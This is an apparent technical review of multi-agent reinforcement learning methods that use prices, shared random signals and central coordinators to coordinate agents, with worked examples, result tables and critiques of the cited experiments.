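A price also lets each policy act on information that the global state omits, but the total order can then exceed the limit. Suppose the first policy learns that its product has become more popular, and that one more unit is now worth $12-q$. At a price of 4 it orders 8 units, so the total rises to 12 and exceeds the limit. If both policies instead follow the recommendations exactly, the total stays at 10, but the retailer misses the best division, which is now 7 units of the first product and 3 of the second.

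Prices work better as the number of products grows, provided that unexpected changes in order sizes are independent across products. If orders for 250,000 products average 5 units each and vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, the total averages 1.25 million units with a standard deviation of 1,000, or less than 0.1%. But if demand rises for every product at once and each order grows by 2 units, the total is 40% too high until the coordinator raises the price.

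A price also takes fewer bits to send than individual grants. In *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (2026), a base station divides a radio channel among agents. Broadcasting a price takes 8 bits, and granting one agent its share takes 32, so individual grants to 32 agents take 1,024 bits. The system uses both prices and grants. Each agent decides what is worth sending at the current price and makes a 16-bit request. The station then enforces the channel's limit by granting only the most valuable requests that fit. If the agents asked for too much, it raises the price for the next round to reduce demand.

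### When a price cannot separate identical agents

Two identical products with values of $10-q$ can share 10 units of space at a price of 5, where each orders 5. A price can fail to divide the space when orders come in large lumps, as they do when vendors set minimum quantities. Suppose each product can order only a full pallet, worth 5, and the warehouse has room for one. At any price below 5 both products order, and above 5 neither does. At exactly 5 both are indifferent, so the price doesn't determine which one orders.

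If each product tosses its own coin, exactly one orders half of the time, and both order a quarter of the time. Average use is one pallet, so this plan satisfies a limit on *expected* storage even though the stock does not fit when both order. Separate prices of 4 and 6 would solve the problem, but setting them amounts to choosing which product orders.

Economists have found the same difficulty in markets. *The Invisible Hand of Dynamic Market Pricing* (2015) gives an example in which the only market-clearing price for an item is 1, but both buyers may walk away at that price because they gain nothing by buying. The market clears only if someone breaks the tie between them.

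Having many identical agents reduces the problem when they share one divisible pool. If 10,000 products each independently request one of 5,000 pallet spaces with probability 1/2, the number of requests has a standard deviation of 50, or 1% of capacity. Having many agents does not help when they must spread over many separate goods. *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?* (2015) describes a market with $n$ buyers and $n$ goods in which about $n/2$ buyers try to buy the same good if they break ties at random. No other tie-breaking rule removes the problem unless the buyers can coordinate after seeing the market.

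A controller can avoid this by ranking the agents itself. In *restless bandit* problems, it can activate only $M$ of many changing units at a time. The method in *Lagrangian Index Policy for Restless Bandits with Average Reward* (2024) scores each unit using a Lagrangian price, activates the $M$ highest-scoring units, and breaks ties at random. Exactly $M$ units then act, but the controller has to send each unit its own instruction.

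## Simulated games with a common random signal

A common random signal only lets agents randomise together. Unlike a capacity price, which gives buying policies information about a warehouse they cannot observe, it carries no information about the situation. It cannot raise the best payoff a team can reach when it has no opponent, so researchers train agents to use one for other reasons, such as making a team unpredictable to an opponent, improving exploration during training, or copying a given pattern of joint behaviour.

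Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Signal Instructed Coordination in Team Competition*, designed a common random signal for competing teams. At the start of each game, their method draws a vector of random numbers from a fixed normal distribution and gives it to every member of a team. The opposing team gets a different vector. Each member's actor takes the vector as an extra input, and an added training term pushes the members to act on it.

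### One range, divided differently in each state

Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough possible signals, agents who act separately can reproduce any joint policy that a central controller could follow. In the proof, every joint action $a$ has its own signal, which arrives in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, and each agent then plays its part of $a$. The signal's distribution changes with the state, so whatever generates the signal has to observe the state. But their method draws the signal from the same normal distribution in every state.

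The theorem survives this change if the agents interpret the signal differently in each state. Let $u$ be a random number between 0 and 1, with the same uniform distribution in every state, and list the joint actions in a fixed order $a^1,\dots,a^K$. Every agent finds the $k$ for which

$$\sum_{j<k}\pi(a^j\mid s)\;<\;u\;\le\;\sum_{j\le k}\pi(a^j\mid s)$$

and plays its part of $a^k$. The interval for $a^k$ has length $\pi(a^k\mid s)$, so the team plays each joint action with the right probability. Suppose the team wants to play three joint actions equally often in one state, and in another state wants to play the first 90% of the time and the second 10%. The agents divide the range at 1/3 and 2/3 in the first state and at 0.9 in the second, so a signal of 0.5 selects the second joint action in one and the first in the other. A normally distributed signal works equally well, since its cumulative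 distribution function turns it into a uniform number. In practice, the agents' networks have to learn where to divide the range.

Agents can use one random number for a whole game. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) defines correlated policies this way, with a single seed per episode that every player combines with the state and the history. Agents could take fresh digits from the seed in each round. If they reused the same $u$ every round, their choices in different rounds would be linked, and an opponent who saw the early choices might predict the rest.

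The repaired theorem still requires every agent to observe the whole state. Gardiner and colleagues also prove that shared randomness cannot produce every joint policy when agents have private observations. A common signal also cannot separate identical agents, which *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) calls homogeneous. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each agent its own parameters.

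### Why agents ignore the signal

A random signal is useful to an agent only if its teammates respond to it too. Suppose two agents can each choose Access or Yield. Let $v(z)$ be $+1$ for half of the signals and $-1$ for the other half. The first agent chooses Access with probability $p+\varepsilon_1v(z)$ and the second with probability $q+\varepsilon_2v(z)$. Averaged over the signals,

$$P(\text{both choose Access})=pq+\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2.$$

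If the second agent ignores the signal, $\varepsilon_2$ is zero, and the first agent's response to it does not change how often the two actions coincide. The same is true with the roles reversed. Training on reward alone therefore gives neither agent a reason to start responding.

Chen and colleagues add a reward for *mutual information*, which measures how much the team's joint action reveals about the signal. If the signal is independent of the state, this is

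$$I(z;a\mid s)=H(z)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log P(z\mid s,a)\bigr],$$

where $H(z)$ is the signal's entropy and $P(z\mid s,a)$ is the probability of the signal given the state and the joint action. Nobody knows $P$ during training, so a second network, U-Net, supplies an estimate $U$. The two are related by

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log P(z\mid s,a)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log U(z\mid s,a)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,U)\bigr].$$

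The last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Dropping it leaves a lower bound on the mutual information. $H(z)$ is constant because the signal's distribution is fixed, so raising the bound means reducing the loss

$$L_I=-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log U(z\mid s,a)\bigr].$$

If $U$ is a normal distribution with a fixed spread, centred on the network's estimate $z'$, this loss is the squared error $\lVert z-z'\rVert^2$ up to a scale and a constant. U-Net is trained to reconstruct the signal from what the agents do, and the agents learn to make this easier. Each agent can improve the reconstruction by responding to the signal even if its teammate does not, so this loss term can get coordination started.

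The information term rewards any response to the signal, even a useless one. With four possible joint actions, the information is greatest, at 2 bits, when the signal selects all four equally often. If the team does best by using only three of them, the information from those three is at most $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. The information term must therefore have a small weight, or it will pull the team towards the action that the team should avoid.

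Another weakness of the implementation is that U-Net receives the inputs to each actor's last layer instead of the actions, because gradients cannot pass through a randomly sampled action. An actor can therefore carry the signal to that layer even if the signal has no effect on the action. This would satisfy the information term without producing any coordination.

### Rock, paper, scissors and a bad fourth move

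The first test was a matrix game between two teams of two. Each agent chooses Yield or Access, and the pair of choices is the team's move.

| First member | Second member | Team's move |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | Yield | Rock |
| Yield | Access | Paper |
| Access | Yield | Scissors |
| Access | Access | Well |

Rock, Paper and Scissors each beat one of the other two and lose to the other. Well beats only one of the three, and Paper never scores lower than Well against any move. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, so the best strategy is to play Rock, Paper and Scissors each a third of the time and never play Well.

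Independent teammates cannot do this. If each sometimes chooses Access, they will sometimes both choose it and play Well. An opponent that plays Rock, Paper and Scissors equally often wins an average of 1/3 when they play Well. Independent teammates can guarantee at most an average of −1/21 (about −0.05) a game, compared with 0 for teammates with a common signal. They achieve this when the first chooses Access with probability 3/7 and the second with probability 1/3.

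Chen and colleagues trained both teams with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. They then drew 5,000 two-dimensional signals and recorded the team's response to each. Before training, the team played each of the four moves about a quarter of the time, and the signals that triggered each move were scattered. After training, the signals fell into three zones of about equal share, one each for Rock, Paper and Scissors.

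A longer version tested whether agents could interpret the same signal differently in different states. It had four rounds, each with a payoff matrix drawn at random from a set of four, and each matrix had a different bad move. The agents observed only the signal and the matrix's number, and learned their total reward only at the end. The teams with signals learned to avoid the bad move in each matrix and to play the other three equally often. They also earned more than teams of independent agents, whose average reward was negative.

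This is good evidence that ordinary training can find the division of signals the theorem describes. It is weaker evidence of how much a signal helps, because even an ideal independent team would lose by only 0.05 a round.

### Predators and prey

In the second test, slow predators chase fast prey around two obstacles and score each time they collide with the prey. Chen and colleagues added a 20-number signal to MADDPG, which trains separate actors using critics that receive every agent's observations and actions. They then tested the resulting predators against prey trained with several methods. The table shows predator scores over ten random seeds, with the spreads the paper reports.

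| Prey trained with | MADDPG predators | With signal, no information term | With signal and information term |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Two against two* | | | |
| COMA | 132.27 ± 9.93 | 133.63 ± 7.22 | 139.27 ± 7.45 |
| MADDPG | 3.07 ± 0.65 | 3.14 ± 0.56 | 3.32 ± 0.47 |
| COMA and signal | 139.37 ± 13.38 | 140.82 ± 15.11 | 145.11 ± 11.55 |
| MADDPG and signal | 2.81 ± 0.44 | 3.13 ± 0.44 | 3.15 ± 0.25 |
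| *Four against four* | | | |
| COMA | 76.3 ± 12.7 | 75.9 ± 10.2 | 78.6 ± 13.1 |
| MADDPG | 41.3 ± 3.9 | 39.6 ± 6.6 | 42.2 ± 4.7 |
| COMA and signal | 57.3 ± 8.8 | 56.5 ± 9.2 | 58.2 ± 8.4 |
| MADDPG and signal | 37.3 ± 3.7 | 38.8 ± 6.0 | 41.5 ± 5.2 |

The full method beats plain MADDPG in all eight rows, by about 2% to 12%. If the spreads are standard deviations across the ten seeds, the clearest gains are about two standard errors and most are one or less. The same trained predators probably appear in several rows, so the agreement between rows adds little evidence. In the two-against-two games, the learning rate also differed between versions, at 0.001 for MADDPG and 0.0005 with the signal.

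The information term's effect is smaller than either printed spread in every row, and in one row it raises the score only from 3.13 to 3.15, although Chen and colleagues call it "a strong constraint to enforce agents to coordinate". Without the term, the signal did slightly worse than plain MADDPG in three of the four larger games. The signal also lowered scores for COMA, a method whose critic compares each agent's action with its alternatives, when COMA predators faced two of the four kinds of prey in the two-against-two games.

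The signal seems to have helped the prey about as much. MADDPG predators scored 8% less against prey with a signal in the smaller game and 10% less in the larger one. Chen and colleagues also replayed one starting layout 10,000 times. There were 3,068 collisions with plain MADDPG on both sides, 3,806 when the predators had the signal, and 2,041 when the prey did. In some of these games one predator drove the prey into the gap between the obstacles, where the other was waiting.

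As in the Taobao tests, no control isolates the effect of sharing the signal. One such control would keep the information term but give each agent its own random vector.

### Learning the probabilities of the signals

*Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues, 2021) studies teams that can agree on tactics before a game but cannot communicate during it, like the two defenders in bridge. Its method uses a small set of signals and learns how often to send each one.

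Their basic game is the left-or-right contest described earlier, except that both teammates must match the opponent instead of avoiding it. Coordination again doubles what the team can guarantee. Most of the tests used a harder version, in which a match is worth 100 on the left and 50 on the right. If a signal sends both teammates left with probability $x$, the team's expected score is $100x$ when the opponent goes left and $50(1-x)$ when it goes right. These are equal at $x=1/3$, which guarantees 33.3. Independent teammates can guarantee only 17.2, by each going left about 41% of the time. Two equally likely signals, one for each side, would guarantee 25, so the team has to learn the signals' probabilities as well as their meanings.

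Training has two stages. In the first, the teammates play a relaxed version of the game in which they share their private information, and the system records their moves. It then deletes the information they will not have in the real game. In the second stage, the system learns to imitate the recorded joint actions with a mixture,

$$\sum_k\mu(\xi_k)\prod_j\pi_j(a_j\mid o,\xi_k),$$

where $\mu(\xi_k)$ is the learned probability of signal $\xi_k$ and $o$ is what the teammates observe. Because the loss compares whole joint actions, it already favours using the signal. If the record contains "both left" and "both right" equally often, the best policy without a signal gives each a probability of 1/4, while a mixture with two signals can give each 1/2. Another term pushes every agent to choose one definite action for each signal.

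In some cases, the relaxed game is a sound source of examples. Cacciamani and colleagues prove that if the only thing teammates don't know is each other's moves, an equilibrium of the relaxed game corresponds to an optimal coordinated strategy in the original. A computer can find that strategy in polynomial time, although the general problem is NP-hard.

In the tests, the method got close to the optimal reward when its examples came from *neural fictitious self-play*, an algorithm in which players learn responses to their opponents' average past behaviour. The same algorithm without signals fell short, as did QMIX and the method of Chen and colleagues combined with MADDPG. The last result does not establish that learned probabilities are better than a fixed distribution, because the combined method also had to learn from rare rewards by adjusting its policies directly. Cacciamani and colleagues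 suspect that this is why such methods struggled.

They also tested a patrolling game, in which two guards have three moves to reach one of four sites before an attacker strikes. The attacker cannot see them, and the defence succeeds only if both guards are at the attacked site. Guards can guarantee success a quarter of the time if they choose sites together, but only one time in 16 if they choose independently. The trained guards reached the optimal reward, and each of the four signals sent both of them to the same site.

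### Exploring together

Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) used a common signal in *MAVEN* to help QMIX escape poor policies in team problems without a learning opponent. QMIX learns a separate score for each agent's actions and combines the scores into a team value. This value cannot fall when an agent's score rises, so QMIX cannot represent an action that is excellent with one partner action and terrible with another.

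Mahajan and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C. The team gets 10.4 if both choose A, nothing if one chooses A and the other B, and 10 otherwise. When QMIX samples all combinations equally, it estimates the value of both choosing A at 6.08 and both choosing C at 11.87, so the agents choose C and get 10 instead of 10.4. According to their analysis, more random exploration can make this mistake more likely.

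Random exploration is also inefficient when success takes a long sequence of joint actions. Two agents who each pick one of two actions at random for ten rounds will follow a particular joint path about once in a million attempts. MAVEN draws a common signal once per episode, and every agent conditions its action scores on it throughout. Each signal value can come to represent one joint plan, which the agents follow long enough to learn where it leads. As in Chen and colleagues' method, an information term rewards the agents when a second network can recover the signal from their behaviour. Without this term, all the signal values could lead to the same behaviour.

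In a ten-step game where the first choice resembles the one above, QMIX settled on a policy worth 10, while MAVEN found the best one, worth 13 (medians over 20 random starts). MAVEN also won more often than the methods of the time on two of the hardest maps of a benchmark based on the video game StarCraft II, and did about as well as QMIX on easier ones. On a map with two corridors, the researchers blocked the shorter one halfway through training. QMIX did not recover, but MAVEN switched to the longer corridor.

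MAVEN's signal is only partly random, because the network that produces it takes the initial state as input. On one map, the network learned to send the same signal for similar starting positions. In tests on another map, drawing the signal uniformly gave worse results than learning its distribution, and removing the information term as well made them worse still. Part of the benefit may therefore come from choosing a plan that suits the situation. MAVEN still draws signals after training, though a team that has found its best plans no longer needs the randomness.

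These results are from 2019 and are compared with that year's baselines. The StarCraft benchmark now has a revised successor. In *AgentMixer*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) group MAVEN with Signal Instructed Coordination and note that most work on correlated policies either focuses on fully observable tasks or breaks the requirement that agents act separately.

### Copying a pattern of joint behaviour

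More recent work uses common randomness to reproduce behaviour in recorded data. In *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2026) first train a central teacher network that turns all the agents' observations and random noise into a joint action. They then *distil* the teacher by training a separate student for each agent to copy that agent's part of the teacher's output.

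A student trained with squared error learns the average of the teacher's outputs, given what the student can observe. Suppose the recorded agents always chose opposite actions, either $(-1,+1)$ or $(+1,-1)$. If the teacher's choice depends on noise that a student does not receive, the student's best prediction is 0, an action that appears in neither pattern.

Lee and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the teacher's noise into cells, one for each pattern of joint behaviour. The size of each cell matches how often its pattern occurs in the data for the current situation. The system adjusts the distances between noise samples and patterns until every cell has the right size, then assigns each sample to the nearest pattern. This is the same technique as dividing the range of a fixed signal differently in each state.

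Students that draw their noise separately can fail to coordinate even if the teacher is clean. In the example with opposite actions, independent students that choose each action half of the time produce a valid pair only half of the time. If a fraction $m$ of the teacher's outputs falls between the patterns, the figure drops to $(1-m)^2/2$, or 32% when $m$ is 0.2. A single common random bit removes the failures caused by separate draws, as the traffic light does at the crossing. Lee and colleagues' trained students concentrated on the two valid pairs once they had a common signal. Agents can generate such a signal from a public seed.

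A fixed plan would earn the same reward, so the students need the signal only to keep both patterns in use. Lee and colleagues also state that $\lceil\log_2K\rceil$ shared bits are enough for any mixture of $K$ patterns. That many bits can label the patterns, but fair bits cannot give three patterns a probability of 1/3 each without further random numbers. The construction, like Chen and colleagues' proof, lets the signal's probabilities depend on the situation. If those probabilities are fixed, the agents must all observe enough of the situation to divide it in the same way.

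The evidence for the common signal comes from this small example, while Lee and colleagues' benchmark results are for students with separate noise. These students averaged higher than the best earlier methods on the original StarCraft tasks (16.7 compared with 15.6) but lower on the revised ones (11.9 compared with 14.0).

Copying can also fail because the students lack information the teacher had. Li and colleagues describe two agents that must cross by one of two passages, each wide enough for two small agents or one large one. A teacher that observes both agents' sizes sends two small agents through the shorter passage. The students cannot see each other's size, so they may jam the passage if they copy the teacher. They do better by always taking different passages. A common random signal would let them swap passages from one crossing to the next, but they could safely take the shorter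 one together only if the signal were computed from both sizes.

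## Simulations of a coordinator that sees the global state

For more than twenty years, researchers have simulated coordinators that compute their signals from the global state. Early coordinators solved for an equilibrium in every state. Most later ones are neural networks that send each agent a strategy, a role or a short message.

### Correlated Q-learning

In Q-learning, a single agent learns a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. *Correlated Q-learning* (2003) extends the method to several agents, each with its own rewards. Agent $i$ has a table $Q_i(s,a)$, where $a$ is now a joint action. In each state, the agents' tables define a one-shot game, and a linear program finds a correlated equilibrium $p_s$, using the estimates as the payoffs in the obedience constraints. The value of the state to agent $i$ is $V_i(s)=\sum_a p_s(a)\,Q_i(s,a)$.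 If the agent receives $r_i$ and the state changes to $s'$, the method moves $Q_i(s,a)$ towards $r_i+\gamma V_i(s')$. If the tables for the next state match the payoffs in the game of chicken, and the program picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, that state is worth 5.25 to each agent. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that receives 1 in the current round has a target of $1+0.9\times5.25=5.725$.

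Most games have many correlated equilibria, so the program needs a rule for choosing one. The first experiments compared four variants, each with a different rule. One maximised the agents' total value, and another maximised the value of the worst-off agent. The tests used a standard set of games, including small grid games in which two players move at the same time towards goal squares and can block each other. Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005), in *Correlated Q-Learning*, report that the method learned correlated equilibrium policies in these games. They also prove that some variants converge in zero-sum games and in games where all players have the same payoff.

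The method is much simpler in the second case, the team problem. The agents have no incentive to disobey, and the program can pick the joint action with the highest shared estimate, so the agents are in effect doing ordinary Q-learning over joint actions. The table still needs an entry for every joint action in every state, which limits the method to small problems.

For games in between, theorists later found that the approach cannot work in general. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, construct games in which methods of this type cannot find a *stationary* equilibrium, one where play depends only on the current state. The estimates may show, for instance, that two actions are equally good for a player, but not how often the player must take each in equilibrium. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* proves that even approximating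 a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard with two players who take turns, which makes it at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game. Later work on coordinators has mostly avoided the problem by studying teams.

### A coach for players with partial views

*Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) trains a network called a coach. The coach receives the whole state, while the players observe only what is near them. Every $T$ steps the coach draws a vector for each player, called a strategy, from a normal distribution, much as Taobao's signal network does. Each player chooses its actions based on its own observations and the latest strategy it has received. Like Amazon's prices, the strategy can give players information they don't have.

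The system learns by the same method as QMIX, with an attention mechanism that lets the team change size. An extra training term, similar to MAVEN's, rewards the coach and players when another network can infer a player's strategy from what that player does later.

In the main test, agents collect resources of three colours, carry them home and catch an occasional invader. They differ in speed and in how well they collect each colour. The map is 1.8 units wide, and an agent sees only 0.2 units around it. Training used teams of two to four agents, and the tests used teams of five, teams of six or teams whose size changed every 8 to 12 steps. The coach recomputed its strategies every four steps, but sent an agent a new one only if it differed from the old one by at least a threshold $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ reduced the number of signals without retraining. The table gives the average reward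 per episode. The percentages are the number of signals sent relative to sending one to every agent at every step.

| System | Signals sent | Five agents | Six agents | Changing team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coach | none | 96.9 | 115.1 | 66.2 |
| Hand-written rule | – | 115.3 | 142.4 | 71.6 |
| No coach, all agents see everything | – | 157.4 | 179.6 | 114.3 |
| Coach, $\beta=0$ | 25% | 175.6 | 203.2 | 124.9 |
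| Coach, $\beta=2$ | 18% | 174.4 | 200.3 | 122.8 |
| Coach, $\beta=3$ | 13% | 168.8 | 195.4 | 120.0 |
| Coach, $\beta=5$ | 8% | 149.3 | 174.7 | 104.7 |
| Coach, $\beta=8$ | 4% | 109.4 | 130.6 | 80.6 |

Halving how often the coach signaled each agent, from 25% of steps to 13%, reduced the reward by about 4%. At 4%, or roughly one signal per agent every 25 steps, the reward fell by more than a third. The team still did better than one without a coach, but with five or six agents it did worse than the hand-written rule, which sends each agent to the resource it collects best and the nearest agent to the invader. As signals became rarer, rewards fell faster in environments that changed more. They fell least when resources always appeared in the same places, and most when the team kept changing and invaders appeared.

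The threshold reduces only how often the coach sends a strategy. The coach still has to read the whole state and compute a new strategy every four steps to see whether the strategy has changed enough to send. A longer interval $T$ reduces both computing and sending. Liu and colleagues trained separate systems with intervals from 2 to 24 steps, and 4 worked best. More frequent signals did worse even though there was no penalty for sending them, perhaps because players need to keep to one plan for a few steps before it helps.

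They also prove a bound on the loss from keeping old strategies. For $n$ agents it is at most

$$\frac{2(n\eta\beta+\kappa)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\eta$ limits how fast the team's estimated value changes with a strategy, and $\kappa$ is the largest error in the learned values. The bound confirms that a small enough $\beta$ does little harm, but it is loose. With five agents, $\gamma=0.99$, $\beta=3$ and $\kappa=0$, even an $\eta$ of 0.1 gives a bound of 300, more than the team earns in an episode. Any harm from changes that occur between two readings of the state is hidden in $\kappa$, which the theorem simply assumes to be limited.

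The coach also helped in other tests, but by smaller margins. In a game where robots put out fires on a grid, teams with a coach that sent signals 15% of the time outperformed all the alternatives. In two StarCraft tasks with scattered teams, the coached teams won 26.1% and 11.6% of battles, compared with 12.9% and 5.8% for a method without a coach. Liu and colleagues write that performance on the first task stayed strong when the coach sent signals only 4% of the time, but the win rate dropped to 14.3%, close to the 12.9% without a coach.

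### Why a short signal can beat the full state

In the resource game, agents that saw everything did worse than agents that saw little and had a coach. Agents that see the state could compute the coach's strategies themselves, so the difference must come from learning. Without the extra training term, the coached team only matched the team that saw everything. In the firefighting game, agents with full views did worse than agents with partial views, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the full view made learning harder.

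*HAMMER* (Gupta, Srinivasaraghavan and colleagues, 2021) includes one of the controls that the Taobao tests lacked. A central network receives all the agents' observations and sends each agent a private message, and the agents cannot contact one another. In the main task, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. Agents learned faster and earned higher rewards with learned messages than with no messages, but performed slightly worse with random messages of the same length than with none. These results, averaged over five runs, show that the learned messages helped because of their content.

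A single number per agent was enough, although the central network received 54 numbers about the agents' surroundings. Agents trained on the joint observation did much worse than agents with no messages. That comparison is hard to interpret because the agents shared one policy network. If each agent received the same 54 numbers and nothing to identify which agent it was, they would all have tended to move towards the same landmark.

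How the central network was trained made a large difference. When it learned only from the agents' rewards, messages helped very little, because a useful message got a low reward whenever the agent misread it or a teammate received a bad one. Results improved when the training step ran back through each agent's network, as in Taobao's system, and improved further with noise added to the messages, which pushes the network to use clearly distinct values. But when the agents could not see one another and depended more on the messages, the version without noise did better, possibly because it could fit more information into each number.

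Researchers still publish learned coordinators without such controls. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CHMAS*, trained one to assign four foraging agents to regions of a grid with 625 squares. Each region has 81 squares, so the coordinator must keep moving the agents to cover the grid. It has a map of visited squares that no agent can see. Rewards rose during training and the assigned regions spread out, but Wang and colleagues do not compare the result with agents that choose their own regions. They also describe the signal's timing inconsistently, with new regions issued every five steps in the text but every five episodes in the algorithm.

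### The case for coordination at run time

In the position paper *Position* (October 2026), Lee, Sathish and colleagues argue that coordinators like these should be a standard part of cooperative learning. They object to cutting a team off from global information after training even where an operator already collects it. In many robot fleets, for example, each robot reports its status to a central controller, which assigns orders and routes, and the robot then finds its own way around obstacles. Warehouses and cloud computing services have similar monitoring.

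Lee and colleagues propose a coordinator that reads the global state every $k$ steps and sends each agent a role, goal or skill. Between signals, the agents act on their own observations and the latest signal. If $k$ is so large that the coordinator signals only once, at the start, this is decentralised execution with assigned roles. At $k=1$ the coordinator signals at every step, but each agent still picks its own action. They suggest training in two stages. The agents first learn distinct behaviours, one for each signal. The coordinator then learns which behaviour to call for while the agents' policies stay fixed.

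Lee and colleagues' central argument is that more training or a larger network can improve what agents do with their observations, but cannot give them the current value of something they do not observe. If the team needs to regroup when such a value changes, agents without a signal have no way to do so. Lee and colleagues cite price signals at Amazon as an example of the same reasoning.

Hierarchical systems already include managers that hand out goals, so critics could call the idea old. Lee and colleagues accept that many of the parts exist, but they claim it is new to treat the signal's content, its frequency and the consequences of its failure as explicit parts of the problem. Liu's coach already fits most of their description, and the experiments with it also varied the frequency. Earlier work rarely measured how fast a team recovers after a change or how it performs when the coordinator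 stops.

### The lane game

Lee and colleagues illustrate the argument with a game in which $N$ agents each choose one of $N$ lanes. Each agent alone in its lane adds 1 to the team's reward, and each agent that shares a lane subtracts a collision penalty $c$. With four agents and a penalty of 1, the highest possible team reward is 4, which the team gets when every agent has its own lane.

Suppose the agents are identical, choose independently and cannot tell themselves apart, so that all must use the same probabilities. If each picks a lane at random, a given agent is alone when the other three all avoid its lane, which has probability $(3/4)^3=27/64$. The expected total is

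$$4\left(\tfrac{27}{64}-\tfrac{37}{64}\right)=-\tfrac{40}{64}=-0.625.$$

No other shared set of probabilities does better than equal ones. If each of the four agents picks a given lane with probability $p$, that lane holds exactly one agent with probability $4p(1-p)^3$, which is highest at $p=1/4$. Equal probabilities therefore maximize this chance for every lane at once.

A coordinator that gives each agent a different lane gets 4. The gap per agent does not shrink in larger teams, because each agent's chance of a collision without a coordinator rises towards $1-1/e$, about 63%, as $N$ grows. With a collision penalty of 1, the average agent in a large team loses about 0.26 without a coordinator and gains 1 with one.

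Nash equilibria can produce both figures, although Lee and colleagues present this as a contrast between Nash and correlated equilibrium. If agent 1 always takes lane 1, agent 2 takes lane 2 and so on, the team gets 4, and no single agent can improve on that by changing what it does. There are 24 such arrangements for four agents. The −0.625 comes from the only equilibrium in which all four follow the same rule. The coordinator helps here by telling identical agents apart, as opposite coins do for two identical workers. It could do this without seeing any state, by giving the agents shuffled lane numbers.

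Lee and colleagues agree that engineers can solve the one-shot game by numbering the agents, but they argue that numbering fails when the right assignment depends on something that changes and that no agent sees. For example, a schedule that only the operator's monitoring system records might assign agent 1 to lane 3 today and lane 2 tomorrow. No rule based on what the agents observe can follow that schedule, including one that always sends agent 1 to lane 1.

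The reply depends on the agents getting no useful feedback. If they could observe the team's reward as they acted, they could try the possible assignments in an agreed order until the reward rose. Four agents have 24 assignments to try and ten have 3,628,800, so this search soon becomes impractical as the team grows. The reply also depends on the coordinator seeing the schedule. If the global state omitted it, the coordinator would be no better off than in the game of private bits.

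### Signals every *k* steps

To test the reply, Lee and colleagues extended the game to 200 steps. Each of four numbered agents must take its assigned lane, and the assignment changes every 25 steps. The coordinator sees the current assignment and sends each agent its lane every $k$ steps.

In the simulations, every version with a coordinator earned more than the versions without one. When the period $k$ was 25 or less, the coordinator responded to every change. When $k$ was larger, it missed some changes, and the agents kept to old lanes for longer. Recovery time grew in proportion to $k$, regardless of the time between changes, because the agents had nothing to relearn and only had to wait for the next signal.

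The schedule determines how long they wait. The changes come every 25 steps from step 25 to step 175, and signals come at multiples of $k$.

| Signal every | Steps on an outdated assignment, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 0 |
| 10 steps | 20 |
| 20 steps | 60 |
| 25 steps | 0 |
| 50 steps | 100 |
| Start only | 175 |

A signal every 25 steps works as well as one at every step, and better than one every 20, because it arrives exactly when the assignment changes. Real changes would rarely coincide with the signals. If they came at random times between signals, a coordinator with a period of 25 would be 12 steps late on average, and the agents would spend almost half of their time on old assignments. $k$ would then have to be well below the usual time between changes.

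The final test switched off the coordinator, so the agents kept following the last signal they had received. In one case the team earned 432, compared with 670 when the coordinator kept working, a loss of about 36%. The percentage loss was smaller for teams with a larger $k$, which receive signals less often. These teams already spend much of their time on old assignments, so losing the signals changes less for them, and their smaller percentage loss does not mean that rare signals are safer in absolute terms.

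Both versions of the lane game are constructed examples, and neither contains a learned coordinator. In the longer one, the coordinator receives the correct assignment as input and passes it on. This shows that a correct signal helps agents that lack the information, but not that a network could learn to produce one from a real warehouse's messy records. The coach experiments are better evidence on that question, though they also used simulated games with a perfect view of the state.

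### Late signals and incomplete states

A signal can be out of date because the coordinator has not sent a new one, because the new one is slow to arrive, or because the data behind it were already old. How much this matters depends on how fast the situation changes. Suppose the prize in the hidden-prize example switches sides with probability 0.1 at every step. A signal that is $d$ steps old is correct with probability

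$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(0.8)^d.$$

The chance that the signal is still correct is 90% after one step, 66% after five and 55% after ten, when it is hardly better than a guess. If the prize never moved, a signal of any age would still be correct. Lee and colleagues likewise argue, in their work on scheduling updates, that a signal's age is a poor guide to whether it is still correct. They suggest sending a new signal when the expected loss from the old one exceeds the cost of an update, which requires estimating how likely the situation is to have changed.

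Signals of different ages can be worse than signals that are all old. In the one-shot lane game, suppose the coordinator tells agents 1 and 2 to swap lanes, but only agent 1 gets the message. Both agents are then in lane 2, and with a collision penalty of 1, the team's reward falls from 4 to 0. If neither message had arrived, it would have stayed at 4. Traffic engineers face the same danger if one road's light turns green before the other's turns red. Attaching a start time to each signal solves the problem for slow messages, but not for lost ones, provided that the agents share a clock and the start time is late enough for every slow message to arrive first.

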